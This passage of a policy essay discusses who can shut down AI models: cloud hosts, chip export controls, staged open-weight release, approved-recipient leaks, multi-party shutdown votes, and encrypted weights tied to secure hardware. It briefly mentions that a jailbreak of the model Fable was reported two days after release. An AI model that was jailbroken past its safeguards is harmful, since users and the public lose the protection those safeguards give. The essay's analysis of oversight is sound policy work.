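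Cloud hosts have more immediate power. A host that offers Kimi K3 as a service can stop its own copy as easily as Anthropic stopped Fable. Customers can then move to another host. Leaving shutdown decisions to hosts therefore addresses the concern that one company would control the model, but not the concern that a government with authority over most hosts would. A host has less control over customers who rent bare machines and load the weights themselves, because it may not know which model they are running.

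Chip suppliers can affect only future machines, unless the chips contain something like Buterin's lock. Just Security published an argument that export controls may delay but are unlikely to stop innovation that spreads through open weights. The controls are more effective against the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that these models need so much computing power and skill that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. Those groups are also best able to buy chips through a front company, so the controls would stop a poor criminal gang more reliably than a hostile government.

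*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises a January 2025 American rule, since rescinded, that controlled the export of some closed weights but exempted published ones. The exemption makes sense because anyone can already download published weights, but it meant that the legal burden fell only on developers who had kept control of their models.

### Hosting a model before publishing it

Staged release only postpones the moment when a developer gives up its kill switch. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity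 Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which let only registered organisations use their strongest hacking models.

Staged release still seems to be rare. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025 and found no mention of it, though some developers may have done it without saying so. Support for it has since grown among people who favour open weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the open-weight developer Thinking Machines, calls safe open-weight models public goods and supports staged releases along with help for defenders. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions as models become more capable.

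A stage's effectiveness depends heavily on its length. Suppose hidden dangers take six months of use to surface on average, and each one not yet found has the same chance of surfacing every week. A two-week stage would reveal about 7% of them, a nine-week stage about 29%, and a six-month stage about 63%. According to the dates in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for only eleven days before publishing it. Some dangers surface much sooner than the average assumed here. For example, Amazon reported the Fable jailbreak two days after the model went on sale.

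A longer stage before publication would concern people who want open models to counter concentrated power, because it would put those models further behind closed ones. If open models are already four months behind, a six-month wait would leave them ten months behind. A reasonable compromise is to make the wait depend on the model. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and much lighter ones for models well below it. They also admit that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after publication, only measures by the wider ecosystem remain, so the response would again depend on hosts and download sites.

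Developers could instead give the weights only to approved users. This works if there are very few of them. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5% with five recipients and about 87% with 200. A handful of courts and laboratories could hold copies on those terms, but a release to hundreds of users could not stay controlled for long.

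### Whether sharing the switch is enough

Critics of developer-held switches fear that one holder will abuse the power. Requiring several people to agree can help a great deal. Suppose that an official under political pressure would wrongly vote to shut a model down 10% of the time, and would correctly vote to stop a truly dangerous one 80% of the time. With five officials who decide independently, the voting rule has these effects:

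| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of failing to stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| One official acting alone | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.03% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but majority voting reduces both errors whenever each official is more likely right than wrong and the officials decide independently. Five officials who all owed their jobs to one president might vote together, which would be little better than one official acting alone.

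Neither American bill shares power in this way. Each gives the final decision to one cabinet secretary, who must consult colleagues but can ignore their advice. The bills also leave the developer's own switch in place. If Anthropic and the government can each turn a model off alone, either could abuse that power against a customer. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is almost 10%.

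Protecting customers from the developer would require a law that makes companies get outside approval before withdrawing a model people depend on, except to undo a faulty update. None of the arrangements described here includes such a rule.

New shutdown powers may also push customers towards models that those powers do not cover. Lawfare described the loss of trust that followed the Fable order. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls, and Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate", though both companies had products to sell.

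In principle, engineers could extend a shared switch to copies on other people's machines. A developer would distribute encrypted weights, and secure chips would decrypt them only with permission from, say, three of five independent bodies. A hospital could then keep using its copy even if the developer or one government objected. The technology is not ready. Tse and colleagues know of no demonstration on a frontier-scale model, and Casper and colleagues doubt that locking models to special hardware would be practical for smaller developers. A related method that computes on encrypted data works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

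Even if the scheme worked, the hospital would not have an open-weight model in the usual sense, because it could not run the model without someone else's permission. That might be acceptable to a hospital that mainly fears a quarrel with one supplier, but it would suit a journalist poorly if their government could influence three of the five bodies. The scheme also would not protect anyone from a model whose unencrypted weights were already public.
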